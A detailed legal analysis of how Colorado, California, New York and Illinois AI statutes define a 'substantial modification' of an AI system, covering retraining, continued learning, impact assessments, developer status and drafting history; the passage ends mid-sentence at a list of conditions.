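# How US state AI laws define a substantial modification

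## Why AI laws need a rule for changed systems

Several US states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by requiring companies to produce documents, such as an analysis of a system's risks, a summary of the data used to develop it, or a public report at launch. These documents can become outdated as companies change their systems, so legislatures must decide which changes require a new document and who must write it. The modification trigger is the statutory wording that sets these rules.

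Colorado, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules for changed AI systems since 2024, but they share no common test for which changes count. Colorado tied its first rule to new risks of discrimination and its second to a change in the system's use. A California law on training data bases its test on functionality and performance. California's law on the most powerful models uses the phrase "substantially modified" but does not define it.

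### Two families of law

One group of statutes governs decisions about individuals. The earliest was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), or the 2024 Colorado act. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. Its duties applied to "high-risk" systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the terms they get.

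The 2024 act divided responsibility between developers, who make an AI system or intentionally and substantially modify one, and deployers, who use a high-risk system. If a software firm sells a chain of shops a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The deployer had to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis covering the system's purpose and intended uses, its foreseeable discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, its categories of input data and its outputs, its performance measures, and its monitoring after deployment.

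The Colorado General Assembly replaced that act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the 2026 Colorado act. It keeps the two roles but applies them to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, for use in a decision about an individual. ADMT becomes "covered" once someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. The new act drops the impact assessment and the duty of care against discrimination, as the privacy advocacy group EPIC explained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The remaining requirements are mostly notices, record-keeping and some rights for people who receive an adverse decision.

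The other family of laws covers frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, and much larger harms. California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy in the legal archive AGORA) addresses "catastrophic risk". This is broadly a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding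 calendar year.

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The New York State Legislature copied these definitions almost word for word in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois came third, with a statute that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as largely modelled on the other two.

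"Deploy" has different meanings across the families of laws. In the 2024 Colorado act, to "deploy" a system is to use it, so the deployer is normally the customer. Under SB 53, the developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data. According to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers systems offered to the public in California, with a few exemptions. It applies regardless of the underlying model's size or whether anyone uses the system to make decisions about people, so it belongs to neither family. The comparison includes it because, unlike SB 53, it defines a substantial modification.

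### How a released system changes

A modern AI system is built around a model, which consists largely of numbers. SB 53 calls each of these numbers a "model weight", a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Many updates change the weights. In retraining, the developer runs the training process again, typically with newer or more data. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as a lender's own past loan files. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the training software shifts the weights toward answers that scored well.

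Other updates don't change the model's weights. Operators usually give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each user's messages, and rewriting a few lines of it can change which job applicants the model recommends. They can also give the system new abilities by connecting the model to tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a company's payment system. Some safety patches change the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, while others add a separate filter that blocks bad outputs before they reach the user.

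Some systems also keep adjusting themselves as new data arrive, without anyone choosing a particular change on a particular date. The 2024 Colorado act makes a conditional exception for systems that continue to learn after sale or deployment.

The statutes differ in which changes they list. AB 2013 lists retraining and fine-tuning. SB 53 lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only for calculating a model's training compute. The 2026 Colorado act has the longest list, and its category of "material update" includes patches, model parameters, default settings and even documentation. None of these laws mentions system prompts or tools. General terms such as "other update" may well cover them, but much depends on whether the statute regulates a system, as AB 2013 and both Colorado acts do, or a model, as SB 53 does. For example, connecting a chatbot to a payment system changes the system,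 but a developer could argue that it leaves the model unchanged.

### Where to set the threshold

AI laws need a rule for changed systems because some duties apply only at a particular moment, such as release or deployment. Without a rule for when a change triggers these duties again, a developer could publish one report and then rebuild the product under the same name, while a law that covered every change would require new paperwork for even minor updates. Other duties don't need such a rule because they apply to every version of a system. The duty of reasonable care in the 2024 Colorado act applied throughout a system's life, and a frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident whichever version of the model was involved.

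Colorado's 2024 act gave deployers 90 days after a qualifying modification to complete a new impact assessment. If every change had qualified, a vendor that shipped weekly updates would have triggered twelve or thirteen assessments in that time, each with its own deadline. Deployers would probably have copied the last assessment and changed the date, so the new ones would have added no information. Worse, a developer might have held back a useful safety patch because of the filing that came with it.

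Legislatures can reduce the burden of a low threshold in several ways. Colorado let a single impact assessment cover a set of comparable systems. The 2026 Colorado act excludes routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes from its "material update" category unless they materially influence relevant outputs, performance or the stated use. It also lets developers notify deployers through public release notes, provided they alert each deployer directly. California lets a frontier developer include its transparency report in a system card or model card, a technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

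When the threshold is too high, the failure is harder to notice. A developer might make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning, decide that the update is not a substantial modification, and leave the old transparency report on its website. The report's risk summaries would then describe a model that customers can no longer get. Small updates can also add up to a large undocumented change if nobody compares the current model with the last documented version.

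An update that falls outside a statute's definition of substantial modification matters more when the statute sets no other deadline for review. The 2024 Colorado act required deployers to repeat the impact assessment at least once a year even if nothing had changed, so the next assessment would have covered a missed modification within twelve months. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the frontier AI framework but sets no renewal date for the transparency report, and AB 2013 sets none for the training data documentation, so developers must update those two documents only when a modification triggers the requirement.

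### Three jobs for one phrase

The most familiar use of a modification trigger is to restart a duty that a company has already performed. AB 2013 requires new documentation before a substantial modification becomes available to the public, and California and New York require the transparency report before or at the same time as deployment. The 2024 Colorado act would have let a deployer use a modified system to make decisions about people for up to three months before assessing it. That assessment had to include an extra statement of how far actual use had matched the developer's intended uses. The 2026 Colorado act instead requires the developer to notify its deployers "within a reasonable time".

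A trigger can also make the company that modifies a system a regulated developer. Both the 2024 Colorado act and AB 2013 include modification in their definitions of "developer", so a company can take on a developer's duties by substantially modifying someone else's system. The 2026 act does this only when the modification turns an ADMT into a covered ADMT.

The frontier statutes have no equivalent clause. Under them, a company becomes a frontier developer through training, and the 10^26 count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*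 (2026) tells companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law now covers them. The advice is compatible because building an application on a model need not involve any training.

A rule for changed systems can also relieve the original developer of its duties. Among the Colorado, California and New York definitions, only the one in the 2026 Colorado act does this. The act stops treating an earlier developer as a "developer" when an unaffiliated person modifies the system in a way that changes its intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted use. There is a decent case for this, because the original firm would otherwise have to keep describing a product it no longer controls. The drawback is for the deployer, whose new developer may be a small company that never saw the original training data. The act requires a description of that data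 only "to the extent known".

A law's definition of a modification can decide both when a notice is required and who counts as a developer, and these purposes call for different thresholds. A low threshold is tolerable if it only requires a short notice to customers, but much harder to defend if it gives a small business the full duties of a developer for fine-tuning a model it had licensed. The 2024 Colorado act and AB 2013 each use a single definition for both purposes. In 2026 Colorado separated them, using "material update" as a ground for notices and "intentional and substantial modification" as the test for who counts as a developer, although the latter also requires a notice.

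### Where each law stands

In December 2026 only the two California laws clearly bind companies. Colorado's 2024 act never had a settled start date. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reports that the state moved the start of its duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Colorado then replaced the act weeks before the new date, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The 2026 act does not repeal the old provisions until 1 January 2027 and does not mention the June date. This gap probably has no practical effect because of a stay of enforcement, which Arnold & Porter traces to a lawsuit against the 2024 act. The older act is now of interest as a drafting model. xAI's legal challenge could still delay the start of the 2026 act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado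 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

New York's governor approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Palfreyman, *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, 2026) on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The Illinois act takes effect in two stages, with the framework and audit duties starting a year after the rest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

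| Law | Signed | Amended, delayed or replaced | Start of main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Colorado act (SB 24-205) | 17 May 2024 | Delayed 28 August 2025; replacement signed 14 May 2026 | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | Enforcement stayed; repeal due 1 January 2027 |
| 2026 Colorado act (SB 26-189) | 14 May 2026 | – | 1 January 2027 | Signed; main duties pending |
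| California AB 2013 | 28 September 2024 | – | 1 January 2026 | In effect |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | – | 1 January 2026 | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | Amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed; duties pending |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 6 July 2026 | – | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Signed; duties pending |

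## Colorado's 2024 definition based on new discrimination risk

The 2024 Colorado act was the first of these statutes to define how much change is enough. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the text of SB 24-205 with both chambers' amendments, defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a "deliberate change" to an AI system that "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Despite the word "substantial", the definition sets no minimum size for the change. Editing one line of a settings file could therefore qualify if it created such a risk, and a full rebuild that created none would not.

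This definition is in section 6-1-1601(10) of the bill and section 6-1-1701(10) of the codified act. The other section numbers also rise by 100, so Lords, in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites 6-1-1703 for the deployer duties in the bill's section 6-1-1603. The section numbers given here are the bill's.

### What counts as a modification

The definition covers only deliberate changes, but whoever makes the change need not intend the risk of discrimination it creates. If a vendor adds ZIP codes to a tool that ranks job applicants, hoping to predict who will stay longest, the change is deliberate even if nobody at the company wants the tool to mark down people from mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a faulty data feed scrambles the rankings, the change is accidental and falls outside the definition, however unfair the results.

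Changes from continued learning are harder to classify as deliberate or not, because a person decided to let the system keep learning but did not choose each adjustment it makes. The act exempts some learned changes, and that exemption would have almost no effect if learned changes could never be deliberate. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, so a learned change can probably count as deliberate.

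The definition also requires a change to the system itself. An employer that buys a tool for sorting sales leads and uses it to rank job applicants hasn't changed the tool, but must complete an impact assessment because it now deploys a high-risk system. The system need not be high-risk before the change. A consultant who turns a general chatbot into a loan-screening tool can therefore meet the definition, because the conversion creates the risk of discriminatory lending.

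The word "new" makes the definition hard to apply when a change worsens an existing risk. Suppose the ranking tool recommends 30% of applicants under 40 for interview and 24% of older applicants, and after retraining it recommends 30% and 12%. If the old version already carried a risk of unlawful age discrimination, the vendor can argue that retraining made that risk worse but did not create a new one.

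The drafting history gives this argument some support. In Colorado's earlier drafts, algorithmic discrimination included any condition in which a system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact, so a large enough increase was itself algorithmic discrimination. The version that the Senate passed on 3 May 2024 dropped that phrase and required an unlawful result. Colorado could also have defined a modification partly by whether the change "materially increases the risk", as a bill in the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) later did. That test plainly covers a risk that gets worse.

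But the vendor's argument has two weaknesses. Algorithmic discrimination means *unlawful* treatment or impact, so a gap that was too small to be unlawful can become a new risk when it widens. Whether a risk is new also depends on how specifically one describes it. "Age discrimination in hiring" may be an old risk, while "rejecting older applicants before a person sees their files" may be new. The argument is also awkward for the vendor, who would have to say that the tool already carried the risk, when the act separately required developers to disclose foreseeable discrimination risks to deployers and to take reasonable care against them.

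The word "any" means that improvements elsewhere don't cancel out a new risk. A vendor might retrain the tool to reduce racial disparities and, in doing so, make it rely more on unbroken employment history, which tends to disadvantage people who have taken time off to care for children. The tool may be fairer overall, but the change still creates a new foreseeable risk. A separate clause protects a company's ability to "identify and repair technical errors" that impair a system's functions, but such a repair can still count as a substantial modification.

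### Foreseeable to whom

The definition doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the risk. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective standard, so a developer couldn't call a risk unforeseeable just because it had declined to test its own product. But a court would still have to decide whether to consider the developer's position or the deployer's, since the two have very different information.

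The most natural reading is that the risk must be foreseeable to the party making the change, since the definition also decides whether that party is a developer. A vendor that retrains a model can see the training data and test the model. But a change that meets the definition also starts the deployer's deadline for a new impact assessment, so an employer could owe an assessment because of a risk that only its vendor could foresee. The act reduces this problem slightly by limiting the contents of an assessment to what the deployer reasonably knows or can obtain.

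Judging foreseeability from the deployer's position would be easier on deployers but would produce a stranger result. A large bank with its own data scientists might foresee a risk that a chain of garages would not, so the same update could be a substantial modification of the bank's copy but not of the garages'. The vendor's duties would then depend on how sophisticated its customers were. The developer's position is probably the better reference point, though the definition's wording allows either.

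A change did not count as a substantial modification if it created only discrimination risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If the developer later discovered that the deployed system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it still had to inform the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of the discovery.

### Whether a harmless redesign escapes

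The vendor could replace the whole ranking model with another supplier's, rewrite the interface and double the tool's accuracy without making an intentional and substantial modification, as long as the replacement brings no new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Because the definition covers only discrimination, it also excludes a redesign that makes the tool leak applicants' medical records or rank everybody at random, even though these are serious defects.

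Few complete redesigns would fall outside this definition. A model trained on different data will usually bring some risk that a careful developer could foresee, such as poor handling of foreign names or gaps in a CV, and one such risk is enough. But the definition would cover large changes only because of the new risks they create, so a vendor with good test results could argue that a particular redesign fell outside it.

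Other provisions of the act limited the effect of this gap. Developers had to keep their public statements accurate whether or not they had made a substantial modification, and the deployer's annual assessment would eventually cover the redesigned system. A deployer might also have to treat a complete replacement as a new system and assess it separately, although the act set no rule for when a changed system became a new one.

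### How the wording changed in 2024

The bill that the Colorado General Assembly first considered, in April 2024, had a longer definition with separate tests for generative and high-risk systems. The definition covered a change to a generative system (one that can produce synthetic text, images, audio or video) that "affects compliance" or changes the system's purpose. It also covered a change to a high-risk system that creates, "or potentially creates", any new risk of algorithmic discrimination.

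| Version | Systems | What the change had to do | Treatment of continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado bill as introduced | Generative | Affect compliance or change the purpose | Excluded if the learning followed deployment |
| | High-risk | Create or potentially create a new discrimination risk | No exclusion |
| Senate committee amendment | General-purpose models | Affect compliance, materially change the purpose, or result in a new foreseeable discrimination risk | No exclusion unless the model was also a high-risk system |
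| | Any AI system | Result in a new foreseeable discrimination risk | Exemption with four conditions, for high-risk systems |
| Senate version of 3 May and final text | Any AI system | Result in a new foreseeable discrimination risk | Exemption with four conditions, for high-risk systems |

Both tests in the introduced bill had problems. Under the generative test, a change had to affect compliance, but the bill didn't say with which rules. The high-risk test had almost no lower limit, because it covered a change that "potentially creates" a risk, and a risk is already only a possibility of harm. A cautious lawyer could hardly have concluded that any update to a hiring tool fell outside that wording.

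The introduced bill's definitions were also circular. An ordinary system could become high-risk if someone intentionally and substantially modified it to make consequential decisions. But for non-generative software, a change counted as an intentional and substantial modification only if the system was already high-risk. Under a literal reading, a company could turn an ordinary scoring program into a loan-screening tool without triggering either definition.

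The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) proposed fixes for most of these problems. It defined a high-risk system by what the system does "when deployed", which removed the circularity. It replaced "creates, or potentially creates" with "results in" and required the risk to be reasonably foreseeable. It proposed replacing the generative test with one for general-purpose models, which kept the references to compliance and purpose. It also introduced the four-part exemption for continued learning, in the wording that became law.

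By 3 May 2024, the Colorado Senate had dropped the general-purpose test from the bill and the definition was in its final form. The House amended other parts of the bill on 7 and 8 May but did not change the definition. A change of purpose now counted as a substantial modification only if it also created a new discrimination risk.

### Connecticut's contribution

The wording of Colorado's introduced bill almost certainly came from Connecticut. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a committee version of that state's SB 2, has the same tests for generative and high-risk systems, including the phrase "creates, or potentially creates". The differences are trivial, such as "any deliberate change" where Colorado has "a deliberate change". The records of the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) give a filing date of 21 February, well before the Colorado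 bill appeared.

Both bills also set 90-day deadlines for updating a public statement and completing a new impact assessment. Colorado added an annual impact assessment. Connecticut's committee bill required a new assessment only after a modification, although deployers had to review each system annually for discrimination.

The origin of the final wording is less clear, but Colorado's drafters seem to have followed Connecticut's amendments to SB 2. Connecticut's Senate amended the bill on 17 April and again on 24 April, the day it passed it, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2024). *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee*, by Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, quotes a new list of consequential decisions that included parole rulings and access to electricity, heat and water. Colorado's committee amendment contains nearly the same list. The definition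 of a high-risk system quoted in CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* also matches Colorado's final one.

This makes it plausible that "reasonably foreseeable" took the same route, but doesn't prove it. A version of SB 2 that the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) filed on 23 April still had the "potentially creates" language.

The exemption for continued learning has a clearer precedent in the European Union's AI Act. Article 43(4) exempts changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after sale if the provider (roughly, the developer) predetermined the changes at the initial conformity assessment, a check it completes before selling the system, and the changes appear in the technical documentation. Colorado's exemption has the same structure but replaces the provider with the deployer and the conformity assessment with the impact assessment, and these substitutions cause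 most of the exemption's difficulties.

### Duties for the company that makes the change

A company that intentionally and substantially modified an AI system became a developer under section 6-1-1601(7). If the modified system was high-risk, the company had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from foreseeable discrimination risks arising from the system's intended and contracted uses. It also had to give deployers documentation, including summaries of the types of training data, the system's known limitations, the tests performed on it and instructions for monitoring it.

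A company that had only fine-tuned somebody else's model might have no record of how the original developer chose its data or looked for bias. The original developer also remained a developer under the act, so the deployer could in principle get the missing information from it, but the act didn't divide the work between the two developers.

An employer that modified a tool for its own use became a developer, but it didn't have to produce the developer documentation unless it provided the system to an unaffiliated deployer. For example, a retailer that fine-tuned a ranking tool on its own hiring records and kept the result in-house mainly took on a developer's duty of care, which was similar to the duty it already owed as a deployer.

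Developers also had to publish a statement on their website or in a public inventory. It summarised the types of high-risk systems they had developed or modified and currently offered, and how they managed the discrimination risks. They had to update it as needed to keep it accurate, and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. Because the statement described types of systems, a reader might learn very little from it about a particular update.

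### The deployer's new assessment

The deployer's 90 days for a new impact assessment, under section 6-1-1603(3), began when the modification "is made available", while the developer's 90 days began when it modified the system. Suppose a vendor finishes retraining its tool on 1 March and releases the new version on 1 May. The vendor's public statement is due by 30 May and the employer's assessment by 30 July. If the vendor releases the new version on the day it finishes retraining, both are due on the same day.

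A deployer could learn of a modification too late to complete its assessment on time. The act contained no separate duty to notify deployers of a modification, so a vendor could update its website on the ninetieth day, when its customers' assessments were already due. The vendor had to provide all the information deployers needed to comply with their own duties, which arguably included telling them about the modification, but the act set no deadline for doing so. Careful deployers would have put a notice requirement in their contracts.

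It is also unclear whether a deployer that declined an update would have had to assess it. Under a literal reading, the deadline ran from when the modification became available, whether or not the deployer had installed it. An employer still using the old version would then have had to assess a change that did not affect its applicants. A court would probably have avoided this result by interpreting the duty to cover only the version in use.

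The new assessment had to contain everything an ordinary one did. Besides the items already described, it had to cover the deployment context, the system's benefits, any measures to make its use transparent, and the categories of data the deployer had used to customise it.

After a modification, the deployer also had to compare how it had been using the system with the developer's intended uses, even though the new assessment was required because someone had changed the system. The act didn't require the deployer to describe that change, compare the old and new versions or identify the new risk that made the change a modification. The general analysis of discrimination risks should have covered the new risk, but a reader might have had to compare the assessment with the previous one to tell which risks were new. That comparison would have been possible because deployers had to keep all their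 earlier assessments for at least three years after the system's final deployment.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees didn't have to complete impact assessments if they didn't train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and made available to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had given them. The exception also required that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. On a literal reading, a small firm using a system that never changed would not have qualified.

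### The exemption for continued learning

A change to a high-risk system, or to its performance, falls outside the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The system continues to learn after the developer makes it available to a deployer, or after deployment.
2. The change results from that learning.
3. The deployer, or a third party under contract to it, predetermined the change when completing an initial impact assessment.
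4. The system's technical documentation includes the change.

The word "and" joins the conditions, so a change must meet all of them to be exempt. Suppose an employer's initial assessment records that the vendor will retrain the ranking tool every quarter on recent hiring records, and the vendor's technical documentation includes the same schedule. Each quarter an engineer collects the records, trains a new version, tests it and installs it. The employer predetermined the change and the vendor documented it. But the exemption doesn't apply, because the tool didn't keep learning after its release and the engineer instead replaced it with a version trained separately.

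The boundary is less clear than this example suggests. The law does not define "continues to learn", and many self-learning systems use a scheduled program to retrain the model overnight. It would be strange if the exemption covered this retraining but not the same retraining started by an engineer. One workable test is whether a person makes a fresh decision about the new version before it goes into use, but this would perversely favour systems with less human checking.

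Exempting any change that the deployer had foreseen and assessed, however it came about, would ignore the first two conditions. That looser reading has practical appeal, because a new assessment every quarter adds little if an employer has already examined the effects of quarterly retraining. A legislature can write the broader rule explicitly, as a 2025 version of Connecticut's bill shows. It counted only a material change that "was not predetermined by a developer" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), which exempts predetermined changes from manual retraining as well as from continued learning.

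A better argument for the employer rests on the word "new". If the initial assessment already identified the discrimination risks of quarterly retraining, the employer can argue that the retraining creates no new risk when it happens. This works if "new" means new since the last assessment, but not if it means absent from the version in use immediately before the change. The act doesn't specify a baseline. The last assessment is the better baseline for the reassessment duty but the worse one for developer status, because a company's own conduct should decide whether it is a developer.

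A planned retraining that brings no new foreseeable risk needs no exemption. That would usually have been the simplest answer for routine retraining with good test results. Summaries of the act can give a different impression. Lords, for example, describes the 90-day assessment duty but not the exemption or the definition of a modification, so a reader could think that every sizeable update started the 90-day period.

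### What a deployer can predetermine

Even for a system that keeps learning, the exemption is difficult to use. A deployer can't know in advance exactly what a system will learn, so no change would qualify if "predetermined" required an exact forecast. The condition makes more sense if it covers any learned change that stays within limits the deployer set in advance. For example, an assessment might specify that the ranking tool will adjust the importance of listed skills every week, will never use names or addresses, and will stop learning if the interview rate for any group falls by more than five percentage points.

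The act's list of required contents for an impact assessment did not include a forecast of how the system would change. The closest item was a description of monitoring and safeguards, including the deployer's "oversight, use, and learning process" for dealing with problems. An employer could therefore complete every item on the list without predetermining any changes to the system.

A deployer that left planned learning out of its first impact assessment could not easily correct the omission. The exemption refers to an *initial* assessment, so adding the planned learning to the next annual one would not clearly be enough. A small deployer that didn't have to complete assessments had no initial assessment unless it chose to write one. It didn't have to complete a new assessment after the system changed through learning, but the lack of an initial one could still affect the status of whoever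 was responsible for the change.

### One tool and three employers

Suppose a staffing consultancy licenses a self-learning tool from a software company and runs a separate copy for each client. The tool ranks job applicants and adjusts its rankings every week based on whom the client hires. The consultancy selects the hiring records that go into each copy. It didn't build the tool, so it is a developer only if it intentionally and substantially modifies one of the copies.

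After six months, all the copies have begun to favour applicants with no gaps in their employment. Assume that this is a new and foreseeable risk of sex discrimination, that the consultancy's choice of records makes the change deliberate, and that the technical documentation includes adjustments of this kind. The outcome then depends on the clients:

| Client | Initial impact assessment | Is the learned change exempt? | Is the consultancy a developer because of it? |
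|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Set limits for weekly adjustments, including employment history | Yes | No |
| Retailer | Described the tool as fixed | No | Yes |
| Accounting firm with 30 staff | None, because the small-deployer exception applied | No | Yes |

The consultancy did the same thing for every client, but it owes a developer's duties for the retailer's and accounting firm's copies because of what those clients wrote, or didn't write, before the learning began. It might not know this, because the act didn't require deployers to show their assessments to vendors. The consultancy would have needed a contractual right to see them.

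The accounting firm's exception depended on not training the system with its own data. If the consultancy trains the firm's copy on the firm's own records, the firm probably loses the exception and should have completed an assessment. The table is based on the assumption that the consultancy uses hiring records from other sources for that copy.

The problem is worse if all the clients share one copy of the model, because the same learned change is then exempt under the hospital's assessment but not under the retailer's. The law could be read to exempt the change if any one deployer foresaw it, but then one careful client could excuse the change for everybody. It could also be read to require that every deployer foresaw it, which would make the consultancy's status depend on its least careful client. Deciding the exemption client by client best fits the duties to individual deployers, though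 it is awkward for the public website statement, which is not made for any particular client.

The simplest solution would have been for the consultancy to write the assessments itself. The act let a contractor complete an assessment on a deployer's behalf and did not exclude the company that ran the system. The consultancy could then have described the planned learning in the same words for every client and, in effect, decided its own legal status. The assessments would have been consistent, but a deployer's assessment would no longer have been much of a check on the consultancy.

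Connecticut's drafters avoided this problem by referring to changes predetermined by a *developer*, so the result doesn't vary by customer. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an amendment offered by eight senators, did the same and left the deployer's assessment out of its exemption for continued learning. The 2025 bills also created a category of "integrator" for a company that builds a high-risk system into its own product without developing or substantially modifying it. Colorado's 2024 act had no such category, so a company that built another company's system into its product had no duties under the high-risk provisions unless it counted as a developer or used the system itself.

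### The 2025 attempt to change who is a developer

In 2025, the Colorado General Assembly considered a bill with the same title as the 2024 law, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, that would have deleted both the definition of a modification and its exemption. The bill would have defined a developer as anyone who develops an AI system or "modifies" one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision.

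This would have ended the arguments about what counts as a new risk and who could foresee it, but only by removing the threshold. Any modification to a hiring or lending tool would have been enough to make someone a developer, including, on a literal reading, correcting a spelling mistake on a results page. Modification alone would no longer have made anyone a developer of software unrelated to consequential decisions.

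The bill offset the lower threshold with new exceptions. One exempted people who offered a system with "open model weights", meaning that anyone could copy, modify and use the weights for free and had enough information to do so effectively. Another, starting in 2027, exempted a company if it did not promote its system for consequential decisions, or if its contracts included a set of terms prohibiting that use. The bill joined these two conditions with "or", but the condition on promotion refers to the contract terms, so the drafters may have intended companies to meet both.

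One of the contract terms had to include a warning to customers that anyone who modified the system "so that it can be used" for consequential decisions might become a developer. This test is based on the system's use and does not refer to discrimination risk. It resembles the approach that Colorado adopted in 2026.

The bill would also have exempted a small developer from certain disclosures if it had raised less than $10 million from outside investors, had annual revenue below $5 million, had been in business for less than five years, and had systems that made no more than a set number of consequential decisions. For all developers, the bill would have removed the 90-day deadline for updating the website statement after a modification, leaving only the general duty to keep the statement accurate.

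None of this became law. When the legislature delayed the 2024 act that August, it left the definition of a modification in place.

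## Colorado's 2026 definition based on change of use

The 2026 Colorado act keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but gives it a new meaning. Section 6-1-1701(12) defines it as a "deliberate change" to an automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially changes its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. The 2024 definition depended on new risks of discrimination, but the 2026 definition doesn't mention them. A vendor can now rebuild a hiring tool, and even make it much more biased, without meeting the definition, as long as the tool's use stays the same.

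Most changes of that sort belong to a separate category called "material updates". The developer must notify its customers of a material update, but the update does not affect who counts as a developer.

### What counts as a change of use

When a vendor licenses a loan-scoring tool to a lender, the vendor's plans, manual, advertisements, settings and licence may each describe a slightly different use. The definition joins the five kinds of use with "or", so a material change to any one of them is enough. It doesn't specify whose intention counts for "intended" use, although the definition of a material update refers to the *developer's* stated intended use.

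Someone must also change the ADMT itself, and that change must alter the use. If the lender starts screening job applicants with its loan scores, it hasn't made a modification, because it has changed only how it uses the tool. If the vendor only rewrites its advertisements to attract employers, the advertised use has changed, but an advertisement isn't naturally read as part of an ADMT. The vendor would still have to notify its customers, because the act separately requires notice of changes to a system's intended use.

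Changes to configured use are harder to judge because the act defines neither "use" nor "material". Suppose the tool sends every low-scoring application to a loan officer, and the vendor then changes a setting so that the tool rejects those applications automatically. If "use" means only the type of decision, the use has not changed, because the tool still helps decide who gets a loan. If "use" also includes the tool's part in the decision, the change is clearly material.

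The second reading is probably better, because the word "configured" would add little if only the type of decision mattered. The attorney general's draft rules slightly support the first reading. Rule 5.2 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a developer's statement of intended uses to list the types of consequential decision for which the tool is and isn't intended. But that rule concerns the developer's documentation, not the definition.

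### Why the risk test and the exemption no longer fit

The risk test in the 2024 act suited that act's duties. If a change created a new discrimination risk, the deployer's impact assessment was out of date and the developer had a new risk to guard against. The 2026 act dropped the impact assessment, the duty of reasonable care and mandatory risk-management programs, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. If the legislature had kept the old test, a developer would have had to analyse discrimination risks just to find out whether it owed its customers a notice. The new act doesn't define algorithmic discrimination. It leaves discrimination claims to existing law and divides fault between developers and deployers.

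If the legislature had kept the exemption for continued learning, it would have had no effect, because it depended on an initial impact assessment that the law no longer requires. The legislature could have tied the exemption to another document, such as the developer's instructions, but an exemption is less necessary under a test based on use, since a loan-scoring tool that adjusts itself every week to new repayment records is still used to score loans.

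Continued learning may still fall under the "material update" category, which covers an "update, patch, release, revision, or new version". A tool that adjusts itself is probably being updated in this sense, because the category includes changes to "model parameters", which the learning changes. A vendor could argue that there is no update because nobody releases anything. The act doesn't specify whether a single notice describing the planned learning would cover every later adjustment. A vendor could reasonably argue that it would, because the act requires notice "within a reasonable time" and doesn't require the notice to come after the change.

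### Material updates

Under section 6-1-1701(14), a change is a material update if it meets these conditions:

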